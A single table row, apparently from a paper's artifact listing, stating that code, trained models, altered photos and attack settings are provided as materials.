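| Materials | Code, trained models, altered photos and all attack settings |
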